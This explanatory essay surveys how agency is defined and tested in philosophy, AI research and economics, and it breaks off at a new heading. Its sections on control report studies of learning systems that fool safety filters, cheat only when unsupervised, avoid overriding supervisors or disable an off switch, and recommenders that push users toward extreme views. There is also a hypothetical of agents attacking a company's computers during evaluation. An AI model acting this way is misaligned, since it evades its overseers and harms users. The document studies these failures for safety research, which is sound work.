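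In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung profiles a system's agency instead of asking whether or not it is an agent. He rates its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, which they updated in July 2026, likewise describe a profile. It has seven capacities:

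- **representation** of the environment, the system's own state and its options
- **goal-directedness**, or having goals and using internal resources to pursue them
- **expectation**, or assigning expected values to the options
- **decision-making** on the basis of those values or other criteria
- **planning and self-monitoring** over a series of actions
- **learning** from the difference between what the system expected and what happened
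- **autonomy**, or exercising the other six without outside control.

A motion-sensitive light switch has next to none of these. The larva of a sponge has a few, since it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand might follow the same path, but the current would completely explain the grain's movement. Chai and Railton put a robot vacuum cleaner at a similar level to the larva, because it learns a map of the room and starts work when it detects enough dust. They see little reason not to call either one an agent, as long as people keep its limits in mind.

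This is a sensible way to compare machines and fits how engineers already talk, but it is less useful as a test. Barandiaran and colleagues complained that most definitions of agency rely on terms such as "goal" and "perception" that are as unclear as agency itself, and the complaint applies here. To find out whether the vacuum cleaner has a goal rather than just a rule about dust, an experimenter would still have to compare explanations, as Orseau and colleagues do, or change the consequences of its actions, as Kenton and colleagues do.

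### What the two sides make of language models

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. A model fails individuality, because its activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. It fails normativity, because it doesn't generate its goals. It partly fails interactional asymmetry, because it doesn't start and sustain its exchanges with the environment. Barandiaran and Almendros call it "a library-that-talks", but they criticise people who dismiss such models as mere statistics. They think a model can carry out tasks that have the structure of a purpose without having a purpose, and can become closely involved in forming its user's intentions.

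Chai and Railton give systems built on such models a much higher profile than the vacuum cleaner's. These systems take actions that change the world, and they work out and evaluate plans and intermediate goals. Chai and Railton agree that people still specify most of the final goals, but don't think this is incompatible with agency in general. They consider it an open question how far the present approach can go towards genuine logical or counterfactual thinking.

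Solé and colleagues' position is hard to classify because they seem to use two different notions of viability. They attribute the low agency of artificial systems to how little such systems have at stake. Later in the same paper, they describe language models that work as people's collaborators as "viable in their own right", but viability there concerns whether a model's range of behaviour stays compatible with what its human partner wants.

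Newer systems have weakened some of the case against language models as agents. The claim that a model doesn't sustain its interaction with the world fits a chatbot that waits for each message better than a model that works through a long task with tools and chooses each step itself. The claim that its activity doesn't affect it is true of the frozen parameters, but false of the whole system if that system keeps notes and acts on them later. Chai and Railton also think the old view that a program can only give back what people put into it is increasingly out of date. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input.

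The claim that all of a model's goals are imposed is doubtful too. Arghal and colleagues' model sometimes fetched a useless key, and fetching it may have been a goal that nobody meant to give the model. If so, the goal came from outside only in the sense that a person's taste for sweets comes from outside.

None of these changes gives a model a stake in its own survival. A company could supply one by making a model earn the computing time it runs on and deleting it, with all its copies, when the money ran out. Solé and colleagues' formula would then give it considerable agency, although its abilities would not have changed. Chai and Railton's profile of it would hardly change. Barandiaran and Almendros could still object that the company, not the model's own organisation, had made its existence depend on its earnings.

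## Whether the criteria agree, and whether agency depends on the observer

A language model that had to earn its own computing time would become much more of an agent by some criteria but no more of one by others, so the criteria evidently don't all measure the same thing. The table below applies five of them to the six test cases.

"Explanation" compares the lengths of goal-based and mechanical descriptions. "Adaptation" is Kenton and colleagues' causal test. "Goal strength" is how well a goal predicts behaviour or, for language models, how much of its ability a model uses. "Information flow" requires both plasticity and empowerment to be above zero, counting everything the system could do. "Self-maintenance" is Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. A dagger marks verdicts that a test's own proponents gave, at least for that kind of system. The rest are inferences from the tests' definitions.

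| Case | Explanation | Adaptation | Goal strength | Information flow | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No: "it wants to stay" is no shorter than "it stays" | No: it would let water past a wider pipe † | None, unless "roll away" counts as an option | No: it has no actions | No: nothing it does keeps it in existence |
| Thermostat | Borderline: its rule and its goal are equally short † | Not alone, but yes with its designers † | About 1 bit per reading outside its band | Yes: readings move the switch, and the switch changes later readings | No: it loses nothing if the pipes freeze |
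| Bacterium | Borderline: its rule is short too | Not alone, but yes with evolution | Low: its tumbles are partly random | Yes: sugar changes its swimming, which changes the sugar it meets | Yes, when its swimming depends on its metabolism † |
| Go network | Yes: "it wants to win" is far shorter than its parameters † | Not once frozen, but yes with its training † | Presumably high for winning, but too hard to compute | Yes, if its opponent's moves vary | No: winning doesn't sustain it |
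| Language model with tools | Probably: the user's request predicts many of its steps | Open: it depends on how well it copes with changes | Partial: most models tested in 2025 used less than their full ability † | Yes: tool results change its next call, and its calls change the results | No: its activity doesn't produce it (for the model alone) † |
| Firm | Probably: profit accounts for many price changes | Yes: it would reprice if customers became more price-sensitive † | Presumably high for profit | Yes: sales change its prices, and its prices change sales | Arguably: sales pay for the work that produces them |

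The criteria roughly agree on the rock and the firm, although philosophers dispute whether a firm can have intentions. The criteria give conflicting results for all the cases in between.

Researchers who study information processing also disagree with each other. Kagan and colleagues require a rule that changes with the system's own activity, which excludes every thermostat, even one that adjusts its own threshold. They add that most people wouldn't want to call a thermostat a true agent. That is probably right, but a test chosen because it matches this intuition can't also be evidence for it.

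### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the tests need only a recording, while others need an experiment, and the two kinds can give opposite results. "It wants to win" is an excellent short description of the go network's past games, but it would be useless under new rules, which the frozen network couldn't learn.

A recording can also make a system look less capable than it is. Kagan and colleagues point out that the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. They also cite work on agents that explore as many courses of action as they can. These agents can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, though their behaviour is much more varied, so agents with quite different aims can produce similar results.

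We can learn about behaviour that hasn't happened from an experiment or from a complete description of the policy, such as McGregor and colleagues' theorist has. Anyone who knew the policies of both mice could tell that the real one changes direction after a long run of slips and the clockwork one doesn't. But nobody could tell from the go network's policy what its engineers would have built under different rules, because the engineers aren't part of the network.

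This is why so many entries under "Adaptation" are "not alone, but yes with" something else. The bacterium is the most interesting of them because, taken alone, it fails the adaptation criterion but passes the self-maintenance one. Both criteria depend on more than what the bacterium is doing at the moment. An experimenter applying the causal test for adaptation has to find what would rewrite the bacterium's rule for swimming, which is mostly natural selection, while the self-maintenance test requires her to find what keeps the bacterium in existence, which is largely the bacterium itself.

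The information-flow column has the most passes because its criterion measures what a system can do and sense, whatever its goal. A go program that always placed its stone as close as possible to its opponent's last stone would pass as easily as a champion.

Persistence and influence can also occur separately. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, measured each in a small simulated world. To measure persistence, he took each coarse description of the system, randomised the hidden details, and found which description the system usually reached two steps later. He then applied this mapping a second time. Without a repair mechanism, the second application changed the result for every description, so none of them picked out a stable thing. With repair switched on, the result never changed. Raising a setting that stood for skill increased median empowerment, the measure of influence,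 from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. Tsiokos says these results establish nothing about goals.

### The thermostat and the cooler

The thermostat meets the information-flow criterion but fails the adaptation criterion. Suppose that at the start of every hour a draught leaves a room at either 15 or 25 degrees, with equal probability. The thermostat reads the temperature, sets its switch for the hour, and takes another reading at the end. When switched on, a heater adds 5 degrees over the hour, whereas a cooler installed in its place would remove 5.

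| Start of the hour | Switch | End of the hour with a heater | End of the hour with a cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | on | 20 | 10 |
| 15 | off | 15 | 15 |
| 25 | on | 30 | 20 |
| 25 | off | 25 | 25 |

The thermostat switches on at 15 degrees and off at 25. The first reading of each hour determines whether the switch is on or off, so it contributes 1 bit of plasticity. From either starting temperature, the final reading shows whether the switch was on, so the thermostat's empowerment is also 1 bit. Both figures stay the same with the cooler, because 10 and 15 degrees are as easy to tell apart as 20 and 15. By this test, the thermostat is as much of an agent after the change as before it.

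The thermostat fails the causal test because it doesn't adapt when a cooler replaces its heater. To keep the room near 20 degrees, it would have to switch the cooler on at 25 degrees and off at 15. Instead, it still switches on at 15 and off at 25, so it cools a cold room to 10 degrees.

The two tests give opposite answers because they relate different variables. The information measures relate readings to switch positions, while the causal test relates the appliance to the rule for setting the switch. A recording of an ordinary house contains no evidence about the second relation, because the appliance never changes. To measure it, an experimenter could toss a coin in each of many rooms to choose between a heater and a cooler, wait, and then record the rule that each system has settled on. She could then calculate the mutual information I(M; Π) between the appliance M and the rule Π. This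 is 0 bits for a thermostat left to itself, and 1 bit both for a resident who works the switch by hand and soon notices what it does and for a thermostat with an electrician who rewires it wherever he finds a cooler.

She also needs to run Kenton and colleagues' check for irrelevant causes, such as a cooler whose vibration knocks the thermostat's contacts into the opposite position. If she disconnects the switch from the running appliance, the resident's 1 bit should fall to 0, while the vibration would keep reversing the contacts. With both sets of data, the informational and causal tests agree that the thermostat alone isn't an agent and that the thermostat with its electrician is.

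### The argument for frame-dependence

In this example, the answer changed with the decision to count the electrician. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal and require four properties, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions. They argue that deciding whether a system has any one of these properties first requires a commitment that the system itself doesn't determine. The four commitments together make up a reference frame.

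**Individuality** depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on the activity. They also discuss a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. We could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers, and the best policy for the "agent" can differ between the two.

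Whether something is the **source of its own actions** depends on the choice of causal variables. A wall hit by a wrecking ball falls with energy from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. To make this difference precise, someone has to draw a causal graph, and Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues for the point that the result depends on which variables it includes.

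Whether a system has a goal, the criterion called **normativity**, depends on a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones. Without one, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could count as having the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues also cite a classic result from research on inferring goals from behaviour, that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, since no action is then better than any other. Researchers get round this by, for example, preferring simple goals, but that preference is an extra commitment.

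**Adaptivity** depends on which changes count as adapting. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if the rule that sets its output must change.

Abel and colleagues then reason that, given a boundary, agency consists of the last three properties together. Each of these depends on a commitment, so agency does too, and whether something is an agent always depends on the frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to future work.

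The premises are mostly convincing, but they don't support a conclusion about every system. Abel and colleagues state them only for "many" or "nearly all" systems, or say only that such cases exist. A system that lacks even one of the four properties in every reasonable frame is a non-agent in all of those frames. The rock in the drainpipe looks like such a case, because it is hard to think of a change in its behaviour that anyone would call adaptation, so the choice of frame may make no practical difference to whether it counts as an agent.

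Kenton and colleagues make a similar concession about their own procedure, writing that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent". If a modeller leaves the cheese out of the mouse example and records only the mouse's choice and position, the procedure labels the position as what the mouse wants. If she leaves out the choice instead, it labels the position as the mouse's decision. They add that how coarsely the modeller describes a system may affect whether the procedure finds any agent.

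This concession is limited, because both incomplete models still contain an agent, and adding the missing variable corrects the label. Someone who records just the position of the cheese will find no agent, but only because she hasn't looked at the mouse. Kenton and colleagues also give rules for choosing variables, which eliminate many frames before anyone runs an experiment. It must be clear how to measure and set each variable, its possible values must cover every outcome without overlapping, and no value of one variable may logically exclude a value of another.

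### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the commitments in a frame "arbitrary", but being relative doesn't make them arbitrary. For example, suppose a passenger is walking towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second relative to the carriage. If the train is travelling at 30 metres per second, she is moving at 31 relative to the track. Both speeds are matters of fact, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other.

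Kagan and colleagues object in a footnote that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective instead of the system, and so not objective. The passenger's speed is a good counterexample, because it depends on a frame and is still objective. "The thermostat adapts" is incomplete, like "she is moving at 1 metre per second", because it doesn't specify a frame. "The thermostat alone doesn't adapt to a cooler, but the thermostat with its electrician does" is complete, and it is true whoever says it. Kagan and colleagues also need a frame, because how they classify their adaptive circuit depends on which variables they count as its state.

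The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists have an exact formula for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has one for agency. But agency has the advantage that some frames predict far better than others, whereas physics works equally well on any steadily moving train.

For example, a reward of zero is consistent with anything the yellow triangle in the gridworld might do, so it predicts the triangle's behavior no better than random guessing, whereas the goal of reaching the red balloon predicts a direct run to the balloon very well. The argument about goals relies on consistency with the data, which is a very low standard.

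Abel and colleagues suggest ranking frames by how well they predict or explain, which is hard to reconcile with calling the choice of frame arbitrary. They could rightly reply that preferring good predictions is one more commitment, but all empirical science depends on that commitment, so it gives no special reason to doubt that agency is real.

Experiments can also show that a frame is wrong, but two frames that count different numbers of agents can both be accurate. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design for learning systems in which an actor learns to choose actions that a critic rates highly, and the critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. One correct causal graph of this design shows two agents with different goals. Another, with fewer variables, shows a single agent pursuing reward, and Kenton and colleagues consider it accurate too, only less detailed.

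At least two graphs describe this system well, but a third, which looks just as reasonable, is wrong. It treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mere mechanism, which falsely implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. The experiments in *Discovering Agents* would reveal the mistake, because the actor's rule also changes when someone alters what it gains from each choice.

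Tsiokos gives an example of a bad frame for information measures. In one of his simulations, a fixed external schedule drives what happens. If an observer treats the schedule as the system's own action, the system's empowerment is 1 bit. If she correctly treats it as part of the circumstances, empowerment is 0. Tsiokos accepts that all his measures depend on the chosen variables and the length of time considered, but he denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because those choices are part of stating what is measured.

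Different goals can predict a system's behavior equally well. For example, a thermostat's policy may fit both the goal of warming a room and the goal of filling a tank. Even complete knowledge of the policy would not settle which goal to attribute to the thermostat, but an observer can settle it by checking whether the thermostat is wired to a heater or a pump.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) want to look further inside the system. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, they object to tests that model a system from the outside, and they count Kenton and colleagues' among these. They argue that a model can predict behaviour without identifying the mechanism that causes it, and that the verdict may vary with the kind of agency the observer assumes. They distinguish four kinds: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and being the real origin of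 one's actions. An observer who expects only the simplest kind may ignore signs of the others.

Their alternative is a mechanism with two levels. The higher level has its own laws and sets targets, and feedback moves the physical parts until they meet those targets. On this view, an action starts when the higher level changes a target.

Finding such a mechanism would be better evidence than a good prediction and would leave less for the observer to decide. But it wouldn't remove the frame. Ohmura and colleagues take the distinction between the system and its environment as given and don't address how a system might determine its own boundary. Someone also has to decide which coarse description of the parts counts as the higher level.

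If agency depends on the observer's choices, disagreements about it are easy to understand, but it is surprising that nearly everyone counts humans as agents and rocks as non-agents. *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* accepts Dennett's intentional stance and treats this agreement as the main thing the stance leaves unexplained. The essay compares the agreement to the evolution of crabs. Several unrelated lineages have evolved a crab's body, and once biologists know that the lineages are separate, they need to explain the resemblance.

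One reader offered a partial explanation for the agreement. Storing and processing information takes resources for any mind, so very different minds should come to prefer descriptions that compress what they see, such as "the cat is chasing the mouse". As the reader acknowledged, this explains the agreement only if the world contains systems that compress well in terms of goals. Agreement alone is weaker evidence, because it could also come from people's shared visual system, and Heider and Simmel's viewers mostly agreed even about moving shapes.

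Another reader compared agency with heat. Whether a bath is hot depends partly on who gets in, but heat is a physical quantity, and scientists once disagreed about whether it was a liquid, a gas or a motion. This reader expects agency to prove equally real but to divide into several concepts, with borderline cases lacking one or more of them. That fits the table fairly well. The thermostat responds to its surroundings and changes them but has nothing at stake, while the frozen go network plays to win but can't adapt when the conditions for winning change.

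## What recognising an agent changes for control

For anyone controlling a system, the most important of these differences is whether it adapts. Suppose a town hides a speed camera beside a road for one day and fines 200 of the 1,000 drivers who pass. It then installs a permanent camera with a warning sign and expects to fine 200 drivers a day. Instead, most speeders brake at the sign and accelerate again after passing it. A lorry's speed limiter is easier to predict because it cuts the engine at the same speed with or without a camera.

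Kenton and colleagues call a change like the hidden camera, or moving the mouse's cheese for a single round, a post-policy intervention. They call a lasting change that drivers can adapt to, like the permanent camera, a pre-policy intervention. A device responds to both in the same way, but an agent may adapt to the lasting change, so a post-policy trial can be a poor guide to the effect of a pre-policy intervention. Economic policies sometimes fail for the same reason, once people adapt to them.

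A safeguard for an AI system may work well on a model that is no longer learning but fail on the next version if that version learned with the safeguard in place. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which a program in training learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

### A recommender that responds to its users

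Some researchers worry that systems for recommending videos or articles push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict and so easier to get clicks from. To prevent this, Tom Everitt and four colleagues proposed in 2021 that engineers reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks.

In Everitt and his colleagues' causal graph, a recommendation influences the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't influence the predicted clicks, so changing them can't increase the system's reward. They concluded that the system had no incentive to change the user's mind and judged the design safe.

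Kenton, Everitt and colleagues later found that this conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. Engineers usually train such a model on earlier users' clicks, which partly reflect how earlier recommendations changed people's opinions.

Suppose earlier users who saw a moderate video clicked on 3 of the next 10 recommendations, while those who saw an extreme one changed their views and clicked on 5. A model trained on these records predicts more clicks after an extreme video, so the recommender learns to show extreme videos. Now suppose users become harder to persuade and click on only 2 of the next 10 after an extreme video. Once the engineers retrain the model on new records, the recommender learns to show moderate videos. Its policy has changed because users now respond differently to influence, although it never received a reward for a real click.

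In the notation for rules, the path is

H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃,

where H̃₂ is how users' opinions respond to what they see, Ũ is how the system calculates predicted clicks, and D̃ is its policy. The original graph left out this path because it contained no arrows between rules. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a system of this kind can be said to influence its users in a goal-directed way.

If the engineers instead used a fixed formula, such as the number of topics a video shares with the user's original interests, the first arrow would disappear and the original verdict would stand. Kenton and colleagues recommend trusting this kind of incentive analysis only when no rule except an agent's policy depends on any other rule. An auditor who examined only the finished recommender could easily miss the problem. She would need to know how the engineers built the user model, or repeat the training with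 records from people who are harder to persuade.

### Two learners that look harmless apart

The actor-critic design, in which one part chooses actions and another predicts their rewards, can mislead an auditor who tests its parts separately. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 2 for going left and 5 for going right. The critic learns the estimates Q = (2, 5), and the actor chooses the action with the higher estimate. The critic's own goal is accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues write as

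W = −(R − Y)²,

where R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. When the estimates are exact, W is 0, the best possible score, whichever way the robot goes. The critic therefore has no use for a high reward. The actor cares only about the estimates, so if an experimenter holds them fixed and changes the real rewards, it keeps going right.

Neither the actor nor the critic alone seems to be trying to influence the world. But if the experimenter raises the reward for going left to 7 and lets both learn, the critic changes its estimates to (7, 5) and the actor turns left, so together they pursue reward.

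The mistaken graph, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019, shows the critic as the only agent. In that graph, the critic's estimates affect its accuracy, but not through the state of the world or the reward, so the standard analysis misses any incentive the critic has to influence either of them.

Adding the actor as a second agent corrects the graph, but the standard analysis covers only one agent at a time. Kenton and colleagues say that it still needs a version for influence that several agents exert jointly. For now, the simpler graph, which treats the whole system as one agent, gives the right answer about influence. For controlling such a system, drawing the boundary widely enough to include all the parts that work together probably matters more than counting its agents correctly.

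### Learners that ignore an override

People who override a machine's actions usually don't want to teach it to avoid being overridden. Langlois and Everitt studied which learning methods teach this avoidance. In their setting, a policy proposes an action, but a supervisor or some other process can replace the action before it takes effect.

Many learning methods keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After every step, they move the relevant value towards

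r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first three methods below differ in which next action a′ they use.

- **Q-learning** uses the action with the highest value, whether or not the system takes it.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the action that the policy proposes.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that actually happens, after any override.
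- **Evolution strategies** have no such table. They try out many variations of the whole policy and favour those that earn the most reward.

If nobody overrides anything, all four have the same aim. To see what happens otherwise, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which the system chooses to do a task either in a simulation or for real. One time in ten, it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In the simulation, it gets 0 for doing the task honestly and 1 for cheating by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In reality, it gets 2 for honesty and 3 for cheating. It loses 3 if it aborts the task. Whenever it enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation, and makes it abort if the policy would cheat there.

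The averages in the last column follow from these rewards.

| Method | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat and has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat and has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Is honest | Cheats | 2.7 |

Each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Q-learning assigns the real task a value of 3, the reward for cheating successfully, and keeps choosing it however often the supervisor intervenes. Empirical Sarsa learns that entering the real task leads to an abort, so it avoids the supervisor by staying in the simulation. Evolution strategies find the policy that behaves well when the supervisor is checking and cheats on the real task. A completely honest policy would have earned 1.8 on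 average.

Langlois and Everitt say the two lowest-scoring methods are arguably the best, because they make the flaw in the scoring obvious to the supervisor. This seems right for testing, though few people would want to deploy a system that keeps attempting something it is never allowed to do.

Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another environment, the system can drink whisky on its way to a goal, which gives it a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore anything that changes their actions, so they drink the whisky but leave their off switch alone. The other two methods avoid the whisky but disable the off switch. A designer can get good behaviour in both cases by recording the moves the system intended after drinking, instead of the ones it made, so that the learner treats the randomness as part of its environment.

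The theoretical results assume that the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and an override can prevent this by blocking an action completely. The environments are also tiny. Even so, the results show why it isn't enough to know that something is an agent. Kenton and colleagues' theorem assumes that an agent takes account of whatever the experimenter changes, but a Q-learner would adapt to a change in the rewards and ignore a change in the override. A useful test for control therefore has to include the controls people intend to rely on.

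### A predictor without goals

If agents are hard to control because they adapt, one option is to build capable systems that aren't agents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is the best-known advocate of this approach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that only estimates how likely an answer is to be true, given a question and its context. One component generates theories that explain the data, and another averages their predictions. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that checks actions other AI systems propose.

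"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. The Scientist AI it proposes would be intelligent but have few affordances and no goals. The paper defines having a goal as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this definition, a program that learns to label photos as cats or dogs simply by fitting the data has no goal, but one that gives twice as much weight to cats does.

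However, a predictor can be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. The robot's critic only makes predictions, yet the procedure labels it an agent that pursues accuracy. The procedure would presumably give a Scientist AI together with its training process the same label. The important claim is therefore the narrower one that the system doesn't try to steer events in the world.

The 2025 proposal warns that a system maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable, much as a recommender might make its users more predictable by making their opinions more extreme.

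Bengio, Richardson and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero developed the idea further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They would label most training text as something that somebody said. "This drug works" would become "the author claims that this drug works", and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the drug works. The aim is for the predictor to explain what people say and want without imitating them.

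They also require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may favour a predictor because of what its predictions bring about. For example, engineers mustn't choose between versions by how accurate they prove in use, because that would favour versions whose forecasts come true because people act on them.

### What would show that it isn't steering

A predictor can steer events even if its forecasts are accurate. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, an object moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. If the predictor forecasts any chance from 1/4 to 3/4 of a step to the right, that becomes the true chance. A predictor could forecast 3/4 whenever the position is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above 5. This would drive the position towards 5, and every forecast would be correct.

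Their formal criterion is that if we swap possible futures that are equally likely given the past, the predictor's answers should swap with them. Left and right are mirror images here, so the forecasts at any position z must satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

The predictor that steers towards 5 forecasts 3/4 at both 3 and −3, so it fails. But a predictor that steers towards 0 passes, because it forecasts 1/4 at 3 and 3/4 at −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on the number of suitable symmetries.

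Such symmetries are hard to find outside a toy example. Swapping the winner of an election, for instance, would require changing many related facts. Bengio and colleagues describe the criterion as a specification, not a practical test of behaviour, and they accept that a training process is difficult to certify from the outside.

The best evidence would probably come from inspecting and repeating the training. An experimenter could train a predictor twice on the same data and with the same random numbers, but have people react differently to its published forecasts each time. If the training is isolated from those reactions, the two results should be identical, and any difference would mean that information about the reactions is getting in. This is Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, except that here the desired result is that the predictor doesn't adapt. The test wouldn't detect a tendency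 to steer that arose by accident.

For accidents, Bengio and colleagues offer a theorem:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

They group untrained predictors by how well the predictors fit the training objective. R is the highest proportion of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that proportion. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated wrong answers to questions about safety, and they expect C to be small because training never rewards causing harm.

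Both arguments are plausible, but the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R. Its reassurance therefore depends on C and R being small, which the paper argues for but does not measure. The theorem also does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse the predictor.

### A predictor inside an agent

The most serious objection to these proposals is that a predictor can become part of an agent through the way people use it. Suppose a short program controls the mouse on the ice. The program uses a predictor to estimate how likely the mouse is to find cheese if it goes left and if it goes right, and picks the direction with the higher probability. The estimates are 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, so the mouse goes right. If somebody adds to the predictor's input that the ice now usually sends the mouse the wrong way, the estimates change to 0.7 for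 left and 0.3 for right, and the mouse goes left. The predictor has no preference between the directions, but the program and predictor together adapt to the changed ice as an agent would.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. Feeding new observations back into the questions could also make the system aware of its situation. The 2026 paper says that its guarantees don't rule out using the predictor in an agentic system, and it doesn't try to show that such systems are safe.

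One proposal is to put any agency the system needs into separate code that people can read and audit, and to let a predictor veto dangerous outputs. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agentic program might propose installing a software patch and the predictor would forecast the consequences. Independent verification and operational controls would cover the rest of the system.

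The veto compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. If releasing it would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 2 percent, the logarithm of the odds rises by

ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.70.

With a threshold of 0.5, the system would withhold the answer. This makes sense only if withholding is the cautious choice. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless car has to make decisions too quickly to consult a person, and doing nothing on a motorway isn't cautious. Bengio and colleagues accept that systems that act need a safe default action.

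Keeping the goal in a short program is better than leaving it somewhere among billions of parameters, because people can read the program and change it. But the predictor can't prevent someone from removing the veto or writing a program with a worse goal. Showing that the predictor isn't an agent therefore doesn't show that a product built from it is safe. The 2025 proposal similarly concludes that technical measures need support from laws and international treaties.

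### Motives and numbers after the event

Sometimes a group of agents has already acted, and people have to work out what it was trying to do. Suppose 500 AI agents attack another company's computers while their developer is evaluating them. Investigators may not be able to tell at first whether the agents wanted to steal the answers or only to understand how the evaluation was scored.

The two motives call for different remedies. An experimenter could try to separate them by repeating the evaluation in a secure simulation and telling the agents in advance how the scoring works. Agents that only wanted to understand the scoring would then have little reason to attack, but those that wanted the answers would still have as much reason as before.

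The number of agents depends on why we are counting them. If all 500 shared a single goal, Kenton and colleagues' procedure could count them as one agent, which would be a sensible way to explain why they acted together. Someone trying to stop them would still have to make sure all 500 had stopped.

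## What economics means by an agent

Much of economics consists of predicting behavior, such as how drivers will respond to fines from a new speed camera. Economists usually assume that an agent ranks outcomes and picks the best one it can afford. They can't observe the ranking directly, so they test the assumption against records of prices and purchases.

### A forbidden cycle

A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more reveals that she likes the first at least as much. *GARP for Kids*, a study of children's choices, traces this idea of revealed preference to the economist Paul Samuelson, who showed in 1938 how to discuss rational choice using only observable data.

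Take a shopper who spends 7 on bread and milk on each of two days.

| Price of bread and milk | What she buys | Cost | The other day's basket | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3 bread, 1 milk | 7 | 1 bread, 3 milk | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 bread, 3 milk | 7 | 3 bread, 1 milk | 5 |

On the first day she could have bought the basket with more milk and had 2 left over, so she seems to prefer the basket with more bread. On the second day she seems to prefer the basket with more milk. No single ranking explains both purchases if she always likes having more.

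That last condition is essential. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything, so a utility function that gives every basket the same number is consistent with any record of purchases. Economists rule out this trivial explanation by assuming that more is better.

The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Write x_t for the basket bought on day t and p_t for that day's prices. Basket x_t is revealed preferred to x_s if

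p_t · x_t ≥ p_t · x_s,

which means that x_s cost no more than x_t on day t. GARP forbids any chain of such preferences that leads from one basket to another if, on the day she bought the last basket, the first one was strictly cheaper.

Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a shopper's choices can be explained by a utility function that rises with the amount of every good exactly when they contain no forbidden cycle. The proof looks for a utility level u_t for each basket and a positive number λ_t, the value to her of a little more money on day t, such that for every pair of days

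u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t · x_s − p_t · x_t).

For the bread and milk, this requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible. When there is no forbidden cycle, suitable numbers always exist, and a computer can find them easily.

Economists also measure how serious a violation is. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an efficiency index that counts a basket as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the cycle disappears, here about 5/7, or 0.71. A consistent shopper scores 1. The inconsistency could cost this shopper money, because a trader could buy each basket on the day it costs 5 and sell it to her on the day she pays 7.

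### How often random choices pass

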